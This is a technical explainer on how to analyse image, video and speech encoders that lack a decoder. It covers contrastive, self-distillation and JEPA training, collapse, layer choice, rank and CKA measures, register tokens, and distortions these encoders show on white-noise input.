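# Interpreting encoders that have no generative decoder

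## Encoders without a decoder and what its absence changes

An encoder is a neural network that maps an input, such as a photograph or a video clip, to one or more vectors (lists of numbers). These vectors are called the input's representation, or embedding. A decoder turns a representation back into an image or a sentence. Image generators and chatbots end in something like a decoder, so a person can look at what they produce. Several of the strongest models for analysing images and video, including Meta's DINOv3 and V-JEPA 2 and Google's SigLIP 2, output only vectors.

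Engineers usually freeze the encoder, leaving its weights unchanged, and train a small model on its output vectors for each task. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) used one frozen encoder in *DINOv3* to beat specialised systems at finding and outlining objects in photographs. This result doesn't show what the encoder has learned about a scene or how it stores that information, because the output is a block of unlabelled numbers. An analyst has to choose what to measure in that block and supply a tool to measure it.

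### From pixels to tokens

Most of these encoders are vision transformers. The transformer was first designed for sequences of words, and *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy et al., 2020) applied it to sequences of image patches. The largest DINOv3 model is a good example.

The model cuts a photograph of 256 × 256 pixels into 256 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Each patch holds 768 colour values (16 × 16 × 3), which a learned linear map turns into a vector of 4,096 numbers, the patch token. The model then adds a CLS token, an extra vector that starts out the same for every image and ends up summarising the whole image. CLS is short for "classification", although, as *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (Scardecchia, 2025) points out, the token corresponds to no literal class here. Four more spare vectors, the registers, help keep the patch tokens clean and bring the total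 to 261 tokens.

The tokens then pass through 40 layers, each with two parts. In self-attention, every token computes a set of weights over all the tokens and collects a weighted average of information from them; 32 such "heads" run side by side, each with its own weights. The relative position of two patches also enters the calculation at this point. After that, a small network (an MLP) processes each token separately. Neither part overwrites the token. Leaving out some rescaling, each adds its result to what is already there:

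$$x \leftarrow x + \text{Attention}(x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \text{MLP}(x)$$

A token's final vector is therefore its starting vector plus 80 updates. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. It has the same width at every depth, so an analyst can read a token after layer 13 as easily as after layer 40. Video encoders such as V-JEPA 2 work the same way, except that each patch covers a small block of space and time.

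DINOv3's 256 patch tokens contain about a million numbers, five times as many as the photograph they came from, so the encoder does not have to discard anything for lack of room. Its training determines what it keeps.

### Training without reconstruction

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a number called the loss. In non-generative training, the loss compares representations with each other and never with a reconstructed input. Non-generative training methods fall into three main families.

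Contrastive learning works with matching pairs. In SimCLR, an influential early version, the training program crops, flips, recolours and blurs an image twice at random, which yields two "views" of it. The encoder maps them to vectors $z_i$ and $z_i^+$, and the loss, in the form that Dutta, Vyas and Roy (2026), in *From Alignment to Prediction*, give for it, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(z_i, z_i^+)/\tau)}{\exp(\text{sim}(z_i, z_i^+)/\tau) + \sum_{j \neq i} \exp(\text{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}$$

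Here sim is usually the cosine of the angle between two vectors, $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates near vectors from far ones, and the $z_j$ come from other images in the same batch. The loss is low when two views of one image lie closer together than views of different images. CLIP, from OpenAI, applies this idea to images and captions, using a separate encoder for each, so that an image should lie closer to its own caption than to other captions. SigLIP, the predecessor of SigLIP 2, uses a related sigmoid loss instead.

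Self-distillation, the method of DINO and its successors, uses two copies of one network. Training updates the student directly, while the teacher's weights are a slow moving average of the student's. From each image the program takes a few large crops and several small ones. Both networks convert their output into a probability distribution over a long list of "prototypes", about 256,000 of them in DINOv3, and the loss is

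$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{x \in \text{large crops}} \; \sum_{x' \neq x} H\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(x),\, P_{\text{student}}(x')\big)$$

where $H$ is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of mismatch between distributions, and $x'$ runs over all the other crops. The loss falls when the student's distribution for a dog's ear matches the teacher's for the whole dog. Prototypes look a little like the classes of an ordinary image classifier, but nobody chose them and they have no names. DINOv3 adds a similar loss on individual patches, and a term that spreads representations apart.

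Latent prediction is the method of the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A JEPA computes a representation of the visible part of an input and predicts from it the representation of a hidden part. In the image version, I-JEPA, Assran, Duval and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture*, typically picked four target blocks, each covering 15 to 20 per cent of the image, and removed them from a large context block. One encoder $f_\theta$ processes what remains of the context. A second, $f_{\bar\theta}$, whose weights are again a moving average, processes the whole image. A smaller transformer, the predictor $g_\phi$, receives the context tokens and the positions of the missing patches, and training minimises

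$$\mathcal{L} = \big\| g_\phi(f_\theta(\text{context})) - \text{sg}\big(f_{\bar\theta}(\text{target})\big) \big\|^2$$

The symbol sg, for stop-gradient, means that training treats the target as a constant. I-JEPA masks the output of the second encoder, so each target vector already carries information from the rest of the picture. V-JEPA 2 extends the scheme to hidden regions of video. Meta trained it on more than a million hours of internet footage.

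A masked autoencoder (MAE) looks almost the same on a diagram. It also hides patches and fills them in, but its loss, $\| D(E(\tilde{x})) - x \|^2$, measures only how far a decoder's output is from the actual pixels. After training, users discard the decoder $D$ and keep the encoder $E$, so an analyst who downloads an MAE encoder also gets no decoder, although the encoder was trained with one.

The difference in training affects classification accuracy. Assran and colleagues froze encoders of the same size and trained a linear classifier on each to recognise the thousand categories of ImageNet. I-JEPA reached 79.3 per cent accuracy, while MAE reached 77.2 per cent after more than five times as many passes through the data. The gap was much wider on iNaturalist, a set of photographs of plants and animals, where I-JEPA reached 47.6 per cent and MAE 32.9. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*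 (2026) reports that the V-JEPA models also do considerably better than VideoMAE v2, a masked autoencoder for video, at recognising actions with a linear classifier. These scores measure how easily a simple classifier can extract categories, not how much information a representation holds. MAE encoders do much better when engineers retrain the whole network for the task.

### Collapse

When a loss compares representations only with each other, the encoder produces both sides of the comparison and can make them agree by mapping every input to the same vector. If $f(x) = c$ for every image and the predictor also returns $c$, the JEPA loss is zero, its minimum, but the representation carries no information about the image. Researchers call this collapse. A masked autoencoder avoids it because its targets are pixels, which the encoder cannot change. Given a constant representation, the decoder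 could do no better than predict the average patch at each position, so the loss would stay high.

Contrastive losses use the other images in the batch to prevent the encoder from giving every image the same vector. If it did, all similarities would be equal, and with 4,096 candidates the loss would be log 4,096, or about 8.3. The loss falls below this only when the encoder gives different images different vectors.

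DINO relies on two adjustments to the teacher's output. Centring subtracts a running average, which stops any single prototype from dominating for every image. Centring alone would allow every image to receive the same flat distribution, so sharpening counteracts this by exaggerating the remaining differences between prototypes. DINOv3 replaces centring with the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm, which serves the same purpose.

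I-JEPA relies on an asymmetric design to avoid collapse: only one side has a predictor, gradients do not flow into the targets, and the second encoder's weights are a moving average of the first's. It is less clear why this is enough. Gögl and Yau (2026) note in *Var-JEPA* that an encoder with constant output still minimises the loss perfectly, and that stop-gradients and moving averages only make training less likely to reach that solution. Mo and Tong, who built a variant called C-JEPA, go further and argue that the moving average does not reliably prevent complete collapse. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, compare anti-collapse design to a game of Whac-A-Mole. They instead propose an explicit penalty that pushes the distribution of representations towards an isotropic Gaussian. Complete collapse is at least easy to detect, because a collapsed encoder could not score 79 per cent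 on a task with a thousand categories.

Partial collapse is harder to spot. Many methods apply the loss to the output of a projector, a small network on top of the encoder that users discard after training. *λ-JEPA* (Demirel, Dominé and colleagues, 2026) shows that penalties of the LeJEPA kind can keep the projector's output spread over many dimensions while the encoder's own representation occupies few. In one small example, the encoder outputs $(X, 0)$, where $X$ is −1, 0 or 1, and the projector turns this into $(X, |X|)$. The projector's output varies in two uncorrelated directions, but the encoder's output varies in only one. In the paper's experiments, applying a penalty directly to the encoder's output increased both the number of dimensions in use and the average accuracy across eight other image datasets.

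### What latent prediction tends to drop

An encoder that has not collapsed may still discard much of the information in its input. Proponents of JEPAs usually consider this an advantage, because a model that predicts representations can ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features* (Littwin, Saremi and colleagues, 2024) works out what is ignored in a case simple enough to solve exactly, a linear encoder of $L$ layers followed by a single linear predictor layer.

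Call the visible input $x$ and the hidden part $y$, and treat each coordinate as a separate feature. Two numbers describe a feature. Its covariance $\lambda$ measures how strongly its values in $x$ and $y$ vary together. Its regression coefficient $\rho$ is $\lambda$ divided by the feature's variance in $x$, and gives how much the expected value in $y$ changes for each unit of change in $x$. A feature with large swings and a lot of noise can have a high $\lambda$ and a low $\rho$. Littwin and colleagues call features with a high $\rho$ influential. If $w$ is the strength with which the encoder represents a feature, then under their assumptions it changes during training as follows:

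$$\text{JEPA:}\quad \dot{w} = \lambda w^{3 - 1/L} - \frac{\lambda}{\rho} w^3 \qquad\qquad \text{MAE:}\quad \dot{w} = \lambda w^{2 - 1/L} - \frac{\lambda}{\rho} w^3$$

The equations differ by one power of $w$ because the JEPA's target is itself an output of the encoder. A feature that the encoder represents weakly also produces a weak target, so training strengthens it less. Setting each rate of change to zero gives the final strengths, $w = \rho^L$ for the JEPA and $w = \rho^{L/(L+1)}$ for the masked autoencoder.

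With five layers, the masked autoencoder ends up representing a feature with $\rho = 0.9$ at a strength of 0.92 and one with $\rho = 0.5$ at 0.56. The JEPA represents them at 0.59 and 0.03. The ratio between the two strengths is therefore less than two in the masked autoencoder and nearly nineteen in the JEPA. More layers widen this difference, and with a single layer most of it disappears.

Removing the decoder also changes the order in which features are learned. Littwin and colleagues trained five-layer linear networks on artificial data in which the features with the highest covariance had the lowest regression coefficients. The masked autoencoder learned the high-covariance features first, and the JEPA learned them last. If training stops early, the two can end up with almost entirely different features. In a toy model of video, where the task is to predict the next frame from the current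 one, a pattern's $\rho$ falls when the pattern flickers or when noise obscures it. Features that change slowly and predictably survive best. These include useful features, such as an object's identity, but Littwin and colleagues warn that they may also include useless slow or spurious ones.

These results hold for linear networks with a convenient starting point and neatly separable data, and Littwin and colleagues say that their extension to practical models is unexplored. The word "drop" can also mislead, because in the linear model a strength of 0.03 is small but not zero. A probe (a small model trained to predict some property from the representation) could scale the feature back up, but a plot of the representation's main directions of variation would miss it completely. Two analysts could therefore both measure correctly and still reach opposite conclusions about whether the same encoder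 kept the feature.

More recent experiments suggest that features can become unavailable even to a probe. Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, varied whether an agent could control a feature and whether the feature mattered for its decisions. A traffic light, for example, matters to a driver who cannot control it. With every reward-free predictive objective Pendharkar tested, probes recovered this kind of feature at near-chance accuracy, even though it was trivial to encode. A version that also trained on reward kept the feature.

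Pixel reconstruction is also biased, towards whatever accounts for most of the variation in the image. In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) solved linear versions of reconstruction and of training that compares representations. They found that comparing representations works better when much of the input is irrelevant to the tasks the designer had in mind, as with heavy fog or busy backgrounds, while reconstruction works better when little of it is, because it needs less careful tailoring of the views. With either method, more data cannot make up for badly chosen views, so anyone analysing an encoder should find out how its developers cropped, masked and recoloured the training images.

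### What the analyst loses

The most obvious loss is a readable output. When an image generator draws a hand with six fingers, anyone who looks at the picture can learn something about the model. Given a photograph of a hand, DINOv3 outputs 261 vectors, which people can't read in the same way.

Attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to a result, needs a number to attribute. An image classifier provides a named number, such as its score for "dog", and a language model provides the probability of a particular next word. An encoder's output has thousands of unnamed coordinates, and there is little reason to expect each one to mean something. In the linear setting of Van Assel and colleagues, any rotation of the best encoder's output is equally good, so the axes that training produces are arbitrary. Real transformers contain operations that treat coordinates one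 by one and may favour some axes, but the coordinates still have no names. The problem is smaller for CLIP and SigLIP 2 because each comes with a text encoder. The similarity between a photograph and the words "a photo of a dog" can serve as a named number, though it depends on two networks.

Interventions become harder to interpret as well. A researcher who alters the inner vectors of a language model can read how its answer changes. Altering an inner layer of V-JEPA 2 changes some of its output vectors, and the researcher needs another way to tell whether the change matters. When Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) interfered with attention in that model for *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, they had to gauge the effect by the model's performance on separate tasks, such as telling physically possible videos from impossible ones.

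A reconstruction loss checks what information the encoder kept. If a decoder correctly redraws the characters on a number plate, the representation must have contained them, because no decoder could guess them. A blurred plate is weaker evidence that the encoder lost them, since the decoder may be at fault. A non-generative loss doesn't provide this check, and the constant encoder shows that such a loss can be perfect even when the representation keeps nothing about the input. Gögl and Yau argue that the divide between JEPAs and generative models is largely rhetorical, because a JEPA has the same structure as a certain probabilistic generative model with parts missing. Their mathematics is persuasive, but the missing parts are the decoders, which they had to add to recover an image or a table.

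### What the analyst is spared

Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, observes that a language model attached to a frozen encoder can write fluent, accurate descriptions from its own knowledge of what usually occurs together, even when the encoder contributes little. Analysts who work directly on the vectors avoid mistaking the language model's knowledge for the encoder's, at least until they attach a decoder.

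Liu's own remedy is to sort V-JEPA 2's vectors into a small set of discrete symbols without using labels, then test whether different kinds of action produce different symbols. They do, but the dependence is weak, at between 0.04 and 0.12 bits out of a possible 3. Liu attributes this structure entirely to the encoder's training because the encoder was frozen, but videos of different actions already differ in their pixels, and an untrained network would pass on some of those differences. Running the same test on an untrained encoder could rule out this explanation, which Liu's random-noise baseline cannot do.

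Encoders also avoid the complications of diffusion, the method behind most image and video generators. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it over many steps, running the same network each time. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) covers both kinds of model. The researchers got representations from V-JEPA and VideoMAE in a single pass, but had to probe the generator LTX Video at several stages of denoising to see where physical information was easiest to find. Joseph and colleagues chose to study encoders because a diffusion model spreads its computation over the denoising steps, whereas an encoder has internal representations that persist. If leftward motion corresponds to a direction in layer 12 of V-JEPA 2, an analyst can look for it there again with the next video. In a diffusion model, layer 12 runs once per step, each time on a different mixture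 of noise and picture, so the finding would also have to specify the step.

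## Choosing a layer and token, and inspecting feature maps

The largest DINOv3 model turns one photograph into 261 tokens, each with a starting vector and one more from each of 40 layers. That makes 10,701 vectors, more than an analyst can use, so every analysis begins by picking some of them. This choice can change a result as much as switching to a different encoder.

### Which token to read

The CLS token is usually the right choice for questions about the whole image, such as which species of bird it shows. If a transformer has no CLS token, researchers average the patch tokens instead. The individual patch tokens are better for questions about part of an image, because averaging mixes information from different places.

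Results can differ greatly between the CLS token and a patch token. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, trained linear classifiers on single tokens from the largest version of DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. Accuracy on ImageNet was 86.0 per cent with the CLS token and 65.8 per cent with a random patch token. On photographs of aircraft, where the categories differ in small details, the figures were 87.3 and 17.1 per cent. An analyst who looked only at single patch tokens could wrongly conclude that DINOv2 encodes little about the type of aircraft.

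Methods that find objects without labels often compare the keys of the last layer instead of using either kind of token directly. Inside a self-attention layer, learned linear maps turn each token into a query, a key and a value. The weight that token A gives to token B depends on how well A's query matches B's key, and B's value is the information that A collects.

A similar choice at the end of the network is whether to read features before or after the projector. A network can match different views of an image more easily if it uses fewer dimensions. Scardecchia interprets the common practice of discarding the projector as an attempt to take the representation just before this reduction in dimensions. The projector's output is closer to what training optimized, and images decoded from it keep less of the original photograph. Users of the model work with the encoder's output, so findings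 about the model should normally come from there.

### The best layer is often not the last

*Perception Encoder* (2025) introduces a Meta model trained contrastively on images and captions, as CLIP was. Its largest version has 50 layers. The researchers froze this model and several rivals, tested each layer on several tasks, and recorded which layers did best. For tracking, they followed an object through a video by matching patch tokens between frames, with no further training. For segmentation, a linear model assigned a category to every part of the image, and for depth estimation, a larger trained model predicted distances.

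| Encoder | Tracking score: best / last layer | Segmentation score: best / last layer | Depth error (lower is better): best / last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder G, 50 layers | 56.8 (layer 32) / 42.8 | 41.5 (layer 44) / 38.6 | 0.249 (layer 39) / 0.309 |
| SigLIP 2 So400m, 27 layers | 51.4 (layer 15) / 45.3 | 44.0 (layer 24) / 42.9 | 0.306 (layer 25) / 0.329 |
| DINOv2-g, 40 layers | 58.5 (layer 40) / 58.5 | 48.7 (layer 37) / 48.4 | 0.279 (layer 27) / 0.290 |

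An inner layer performed best in eight of these nine comparisons. Performance dropped less towards the last layer when the task resembled the model's training. DINOv2's last layer is nearly as good as its best on these spatial tasks, but when the researchers connected it to a language model and tested the combination on reading text in images, performance peaked at DINOv2's middle layers and then fell sharply.

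The Perception Encoder's attention weights suggest why tracking peaks at layer 32. Through that layer, patch tokens collect information mostly from their neighbourhood. At layer 33, a few background tokens abruptly begin to receive attention from all the others. The paper calls the last 18 layers a "decoder" for global information, although they output no image. Tracking needs tokens that describe their own part of the image, so it does best just before this change. Tasks that depend on recognising objects, or that put a larger trained model on top of the encoder, can use the global tokens and peak later. The best layer therefore depends on how it is measured as well as on the encoder. Joseph and colleagues found another mid-depth peak, for physical quantities in V-JEPA 2.

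Research on speech encoders shows the same pattern with tighter controls. In *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) trained two 12-layer models from scratch and tested every layer with small probes. Wav2vec 2.0 learns contrastively, while HuBERT learns to predict cluster labels for hidden stretches of audio. In both models, absolute pitch was easiest to recover from layer 1 at every stage of training, while pitch relative to the speaker's own range peaked in the middle layers. Phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language, were clearest at layer 9 of HuBERT and layer 8 of wav2vec 2.0. The probe score for word stress in wav2vec 2.0 fell from 0.88 at layer 8 to 0.64 in the top two layers.

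HuBERT is trained in two stages. The second starts from scratch, using new target labels from layer 6 of the first-stage model. After 250,000 updates, phonemes were clearest at layer 5 in the first-stage model and at layer 9 in the second. Both models had the same architecture, type of loss and number of updates, so the new targets probably caused the shift. A layer chosen for one release of a model may therefore be wrong for the next, even if the architecture is the same.

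Speaker identity follows a less regular pattern across layers. *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information* (2025) found that it peaks in the early layers of wav2vec 2.0 and sometimes again in the final layer, and *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (2025) reports a similar recovery at the top of certain speech encoders. An analyst who tests only three or four layers could miss a second peak. Testing every layer takes little extra encoder computation, since a single pass produces all of their outputs. But the highest of 50 scores is partly due to chance, so an analyst should choose the layer on one set of images and report its score on another.

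### Measuring shape without labels

Comparing layers on a task requires labels. Without them, an analyst can still measure how widely the vectors spread. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, proposed the effective rank for this purpose. Stack the vectors for $N$ images as the rows of a matrix $Z$ and compute its singular values $\sigma_k$, which measure how far the data extends along each of its main directions. Then

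$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j} + \epsilon, \qquad \text{RankMe}(Z) = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents a logarithm of zero. The result is roughly the number of directions in real use.

Suppose a matrix has normalised singular values (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). The sum in the exponent is log 2, so the effective rank is 2. For a second matrix with values (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), the large value contributes 0.030 to the sum and each small one contributes 0.046. The total is 0.168, so the effective rank is about 1.2. Ordinary rank counts every non-zero singular value, so it is 2 for the first matrix and 4 for the second, the opposite order from effective rank.

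Garrido and colleagues tested the measure on 110 models from five training methods, using about 25,600 images for each estimate. They computed it on the projector's output and compared it with the accuracy of classifiers on the encoder's output. Within a method, models with a low rank tended to do worse, but a high rank did not guarantee good accuracy. On a set of car photographs, for example, the best model from one method did not have the highest rank. Random vectors would also score close to the maximum. Garrido and colleagues advise against using the measure to compare different methods, so for someone with a single downloaded encoder it is mainly useful as a warning of partial collapse. It is worth computing on the encoder's output as well, because in Demirel and colleagues' example the projector's output is spread out and the encoder's is not.

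In *InsideSSL*, Sadok and Alameda-Pineda (2026) applied a closely related measure to every layer of several speech encoders. In most of them, entropy declined gradually from about 0.82 of its maximum to 0.75. In wav2vec 2.0 it dropped sharply around layer 11, close to the depth where Tanibata and colleagues' probes for phonemes and stress also got worse. In this case, the entropy curve identified the degraded layers without labels. But a mel spectrogram, a chart of a sound's frequencies over time, scored about as low as the collapsed layers, even though it preserves much acoustic detail. Low entropy means that a few directions dominate, but the others can still carry information.

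Scores from the two papers are not interchangeable, because Sadok and Alameda-Pineda compute entropy from the squared singular values. Squaring would change the effective rank in the example above from 1.2 to 1.003.

Analysts also want to know whether two layers, or two encoders, represent the same images in a similar way. They can't compare coordinates directly, because the axes are largely arbitrary and the widths may differ. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares patterns of similarity instead. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two sets of vectors, with one row per image and the mean subtracted from every column. The table $XX^\top$ then lists how similar each pair of images is in one representation, and $YY^\top$ does the same for the other. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between these two tables. The linear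 version is

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|^2}{\|X^\top X\| \, \|Y^\top Y\|}$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and rotating or uniformly rescaling either representation leaves it unchanged.

With too few images, CKA is high for almost any pair of representations. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes that CKA tends towards 1, even for random and unrelated matrices, as the number of features per sample grows. For two matrices of independent Gaussian noise, each with $n$ rows (images) and $p$ columns (features), the expected score is roughly $p/(n+p)$. At DINOv3's width of 4,096, that is 0.89 with 500 images and 0.29 with 10,000.

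The bias is usually smaller for real representations, because a few directions carry most of their variation. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that the bias grows with a representation's intrinsic dimensionality, and in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA between vision models stabilized at about 10,000 ImageNet images. A debiased version of CKA, which ranges from −1 to 1, can't remove the bias completely, because CKA has no unbiased estimator, as Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) show in *Centered Kernel Distance*. They recommend a related distance that has one.

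CKA has other problems that more images don't solve. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures* also describes attacks that raise or lower the score without changing how the network behaves, and CKA is sensitive to a shift in a subset of the vectors. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that irrelevant noise can lower the score between otherwise identical representations. CKA alone therefore can't establish whether two encoders work alike. A quick check is to shuffle the rows of $Y$, so that the images no longer match, and compute the score again. The result estimates how much of the original score comes from chance.

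### How feature maps are made

Analysts also turn tokens into pictures, because a single number can't show where in an image something happens. To make an attention map, they take the CLS token's attention weights on the patches in the last layer, average them over the heads, and arrange them in a grid. DINOv3's 256 patches form a 16 × 16 grid, which they enlarge to the size of the photograph. A norm map instead shows the length of each patch token's vector.

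Colour maps use principal component analysis (PCA). The analyst stacks the patch tokens of one or more images, subtracts their mean, and finds the three directions along which they vary most. Each patch's coordinates along these directions, once rescaled, set its amounts of red, green and blue. Patches of similar colour are similar along those three directions but may differ along thousands of others, so a caption should state what share of the variance the three directions hold. The colours have no fixed meaning, so red in one photograph is unrelated to red in another if the analyst fits the directions to each photograph separately.

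Maps like these are well regarded largely because of the original DINO. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), Caron, Touvron and colleagues kept the patches that together received 60 per cent of the attention and compared the resulting shapes with hand-drawn outlines of objects. They measured the match with the Jaccard index, which divides the area two shapes share by the area they cover together. DINO, which saw no outlines during training, scored 45.9 per cent, while a similar network trained with labels scored 27.3 per cent.

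Darcet and colleagues got disappointing results when they ran LOST, an object-finding method designed around DINO, on DINO's successor, DINOv2. DINOv2's attention maps had bright specks in empty parts of the background.

### Artifact tokens and registers

The specks came from a few unusually long vectors. In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch tokens had a length below 100, but 2.37 per cent had a length above 150. Darcet and colleagues report that the long tokens are typically about ten times as long as the rest. At that ratio, they would account for about 71 per cent of the total squared length, so they can dominate a colour map, an effective rank or a CKA score computed from patch tokens.

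These outliers emerged around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of training. They appeared on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as plain sky. A linear model could identify the position of an ordinary token 41.7 per cent of the time, but that of an outlier only 22.8 per cent. It also reconstructed the pixels of outlier patches less accurately. But when the aircraft photographs were classified from a single token, accuracy was 79.1 per cent with an outlier and 17.1 per cent with an ordinary token. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses the tokens of uninformative patches to store information about the whole image.

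Their remedy was to add registers like DINOv3's, which are extra tokens that store information but belong to no patch. Users normally discard them at the output. Models trained with registers no longer had the outliers. On PASCAL VOC 2007, the share of images in which LOST found an object rose from 35.3 to 55.4 per cent for DINOv2 but fell from 38.8 to 37.1 per cent for OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, so removing outliers does not always help.

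Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, 2026) repeated the analysis on more models and found that a bright spot in an attention map isn't always a token with a large norm. DINOv2-L's attention maps have bright spots where the norm map looks normal. The team also found outliers in fairly small models, although Darcet and colleagues had associated outliers mainly with large ones. An analyst who wants to rule out artifacts should therefore draw both maps for models of any size.

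Most analysts can't retrain an encoder, but later methods add registers to one that is already trained. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the outliers in one OpenCLIP model to fewer than ten neurons in one layer. Their method appends a token of zeros to the input, copies each such neuron's highest activation to that token, and sets the neuron to zero everywhere else. The outliers then form in the added token instead of in the image. On a standard segmentation test, this raised DINOv2-L's score from 48.2 to 49.1, matching a version trained with registers. Setting the neurons to zero without adding the token reduced an OpenCLIP model's ImageNet performance by about 20 per cent, which suggests that the network needs the storage.

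Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) instead train a copy of the encoder, with registers added, to imitate the original (*Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers*). SigLIP 2 needs more care, because *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found two sources of outliers in it and had to apply the extra-token method recursively.

Researchers disagree about what the outliers contain. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026) proposed that they carry texture. The paper used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each vector as a sum of a few learned directions, and had a vision-language model describe the patches on which each direction was most active. The descriptions for outliers mostly mentioned texture and background. But the model would describe a patch of sky as sky whatever its token stored, so this method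 could hardly have detected information about the whole image. The paper also treated the longest 2.37 per cent of DINOv2-small's tokens as outliers. Darcet and colleagues had found no separate group of outliers in DINOv2 models of that size, so these may have been ordinary tokens. For both reasons, the classification results remain the better evidence.

### What encoders output for white noise

Registers deal with a small number of bad tokens, but even with them, DINOv3's patch tokens have a distortion that runs through the whole grid. Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026) exposed it in *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* by giving frozen encoders an image with nothing in it. Pareidolia is the tendency to see faces in clouds and other random shapes.

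The test image is 448 × 448 pixels of white noise. Each colour value is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2, cut off at 0 and 1. The researchers collect the last-layer keys of all the patches, subtract their mean, and find the directions of greatest variance, as for a colour map. Each patch has a coefficient $c_a$ along each direction, and the coefficients for one direction form a map over the patch grid. Since the noise in neighbouring patches is independent, any smooth pattern in the map must come from the model.

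Moran's $I$, a statistic from geography, measures how smooth the map is:

$$I = \frac{N}{W} \cdot \frac{\sum_{a,b} w_{ab}\, c_a c_b}{\sum_a c_a^2}$$

Here $N$ is the number of patches, $w_{ab}$ is 1 if patches $a$ and $b$ share an edge and 0 otherwise, and $W$ is the sum of all the $w_{ab}$. The statistic approaches 1 when neighbours have similar coefficients and stays near 0 when there is no pattern. Lin and colleagues count a direction as coherent if $I$ exceeds its expected value by at least $3/\sqrt{N}$. For a model with 16-pixel patches, 784 in total, the threshold for $I$ is about 0.11. They start from the direction with the most variance and stop at the first one that fails this test.

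In DINOv3-B, a mid-sized version of DINOv3, 13 of 768 directions passed, and the leading ones formed smooth waves across the image, with $I$ between 0.96 and 1.00. In DINOv2-B, 62 passed. The original DINO showed only weak gradients.

The patterns seen on noise persist on photographs, so they can't be dismissed as a harmless response to input unlike the training data. On 500 ordinary photographs, the coherent directions of DINOv2-B made up 8 per cent of all directions but accounted for 53 per cent of the variance between patches. In DINOv3-B, the coherent directions made up 2 per cent and accounted for 65 per cent of the variance.

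This matters for any method that compares patches by their raw similarity. TokenCut, for example, links patches with similar keys and cuts the resulting graph in two to separate an object from its background. Given 50 different noise images, TokenCut drew the same box on all 50 with DINOv3-B and on 46 with DINOv2-B. On the VOC 2007 photographs, it located an object in 68.7 per cent of images with the older DINO-B, 47.7 per cent with DINOv2-B and 42.5 per cent with DINOv3-B.

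Lin and colleagues then scaled down the coherent directions so that the variance of each on noise matched the median variance of the remaining directions. This takes one noise image and no training or labels. TokenCut's success rate rose to 65.4 per cent with DINOv2-B and 68.1 per cent with DINOv3-B, almost level with DINO. On COCO20K, a harder set of photographs, the rate with DINOv3-B rose from 27.0 to 58.7 per cent. The largest gain came in separating moving objects from the background of a video, where DINOv3-L's score rose from 18.6 to 78.5. The gain was smaller when TokenCut compared the encoder's final tokens instead of the keys, at about 10 points rather than about 26 with DINOv3-B on VOC 2007.

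Shrinking the same number of random directions had no effect, and removing the leading principal directions of natural photographs made four of the six models worse. Classifiers and segmentation models trained on DINOv3-B's tokens scored the same with and without the correction. Even without it, the representation contained the information about objects, but at too small a scale for TokenCut to detect. A trained model can undo a difference in scale. Littwin and colleagues' linear theory also implies that a probe can recover information that a plot doesn't show.

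Adding DINOv3-B's noise pattern to the keys of the original DINO lowered object discovery to about DINOv3-B's level. Adding the pattern after shuffling it across the patches, which destroyed its spatial structure, lowered object discovery just as far. The damage therefore comes from how much of the variance these directions take up, which complicates the comparison with seeing faces in clouds. The smooth waves are mainly a way to find the directions. Only a patch's place in the grid stays the same from one noise image to the next, so whatever recurs in the response must depend on position. Yet RASA, an earlier method that removes the directions from which a linear model can predict a patch's coordinates, brought DINOv3-B only to 56.0 per cent.

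Lin and colleagues trace the problem to losses that act on individual patches. In 24 models, they measured the share of the response that recurs across noise images. This share was 0.08 to 0.24 in models whose loss acts only on the whole image, and 0.48 to 0.96 in models with a patch-level loss, including I-JEPA at 0.54. MAE scored 0.67 even though it trains with a decoder, so the lack of a decoder is not the cause.

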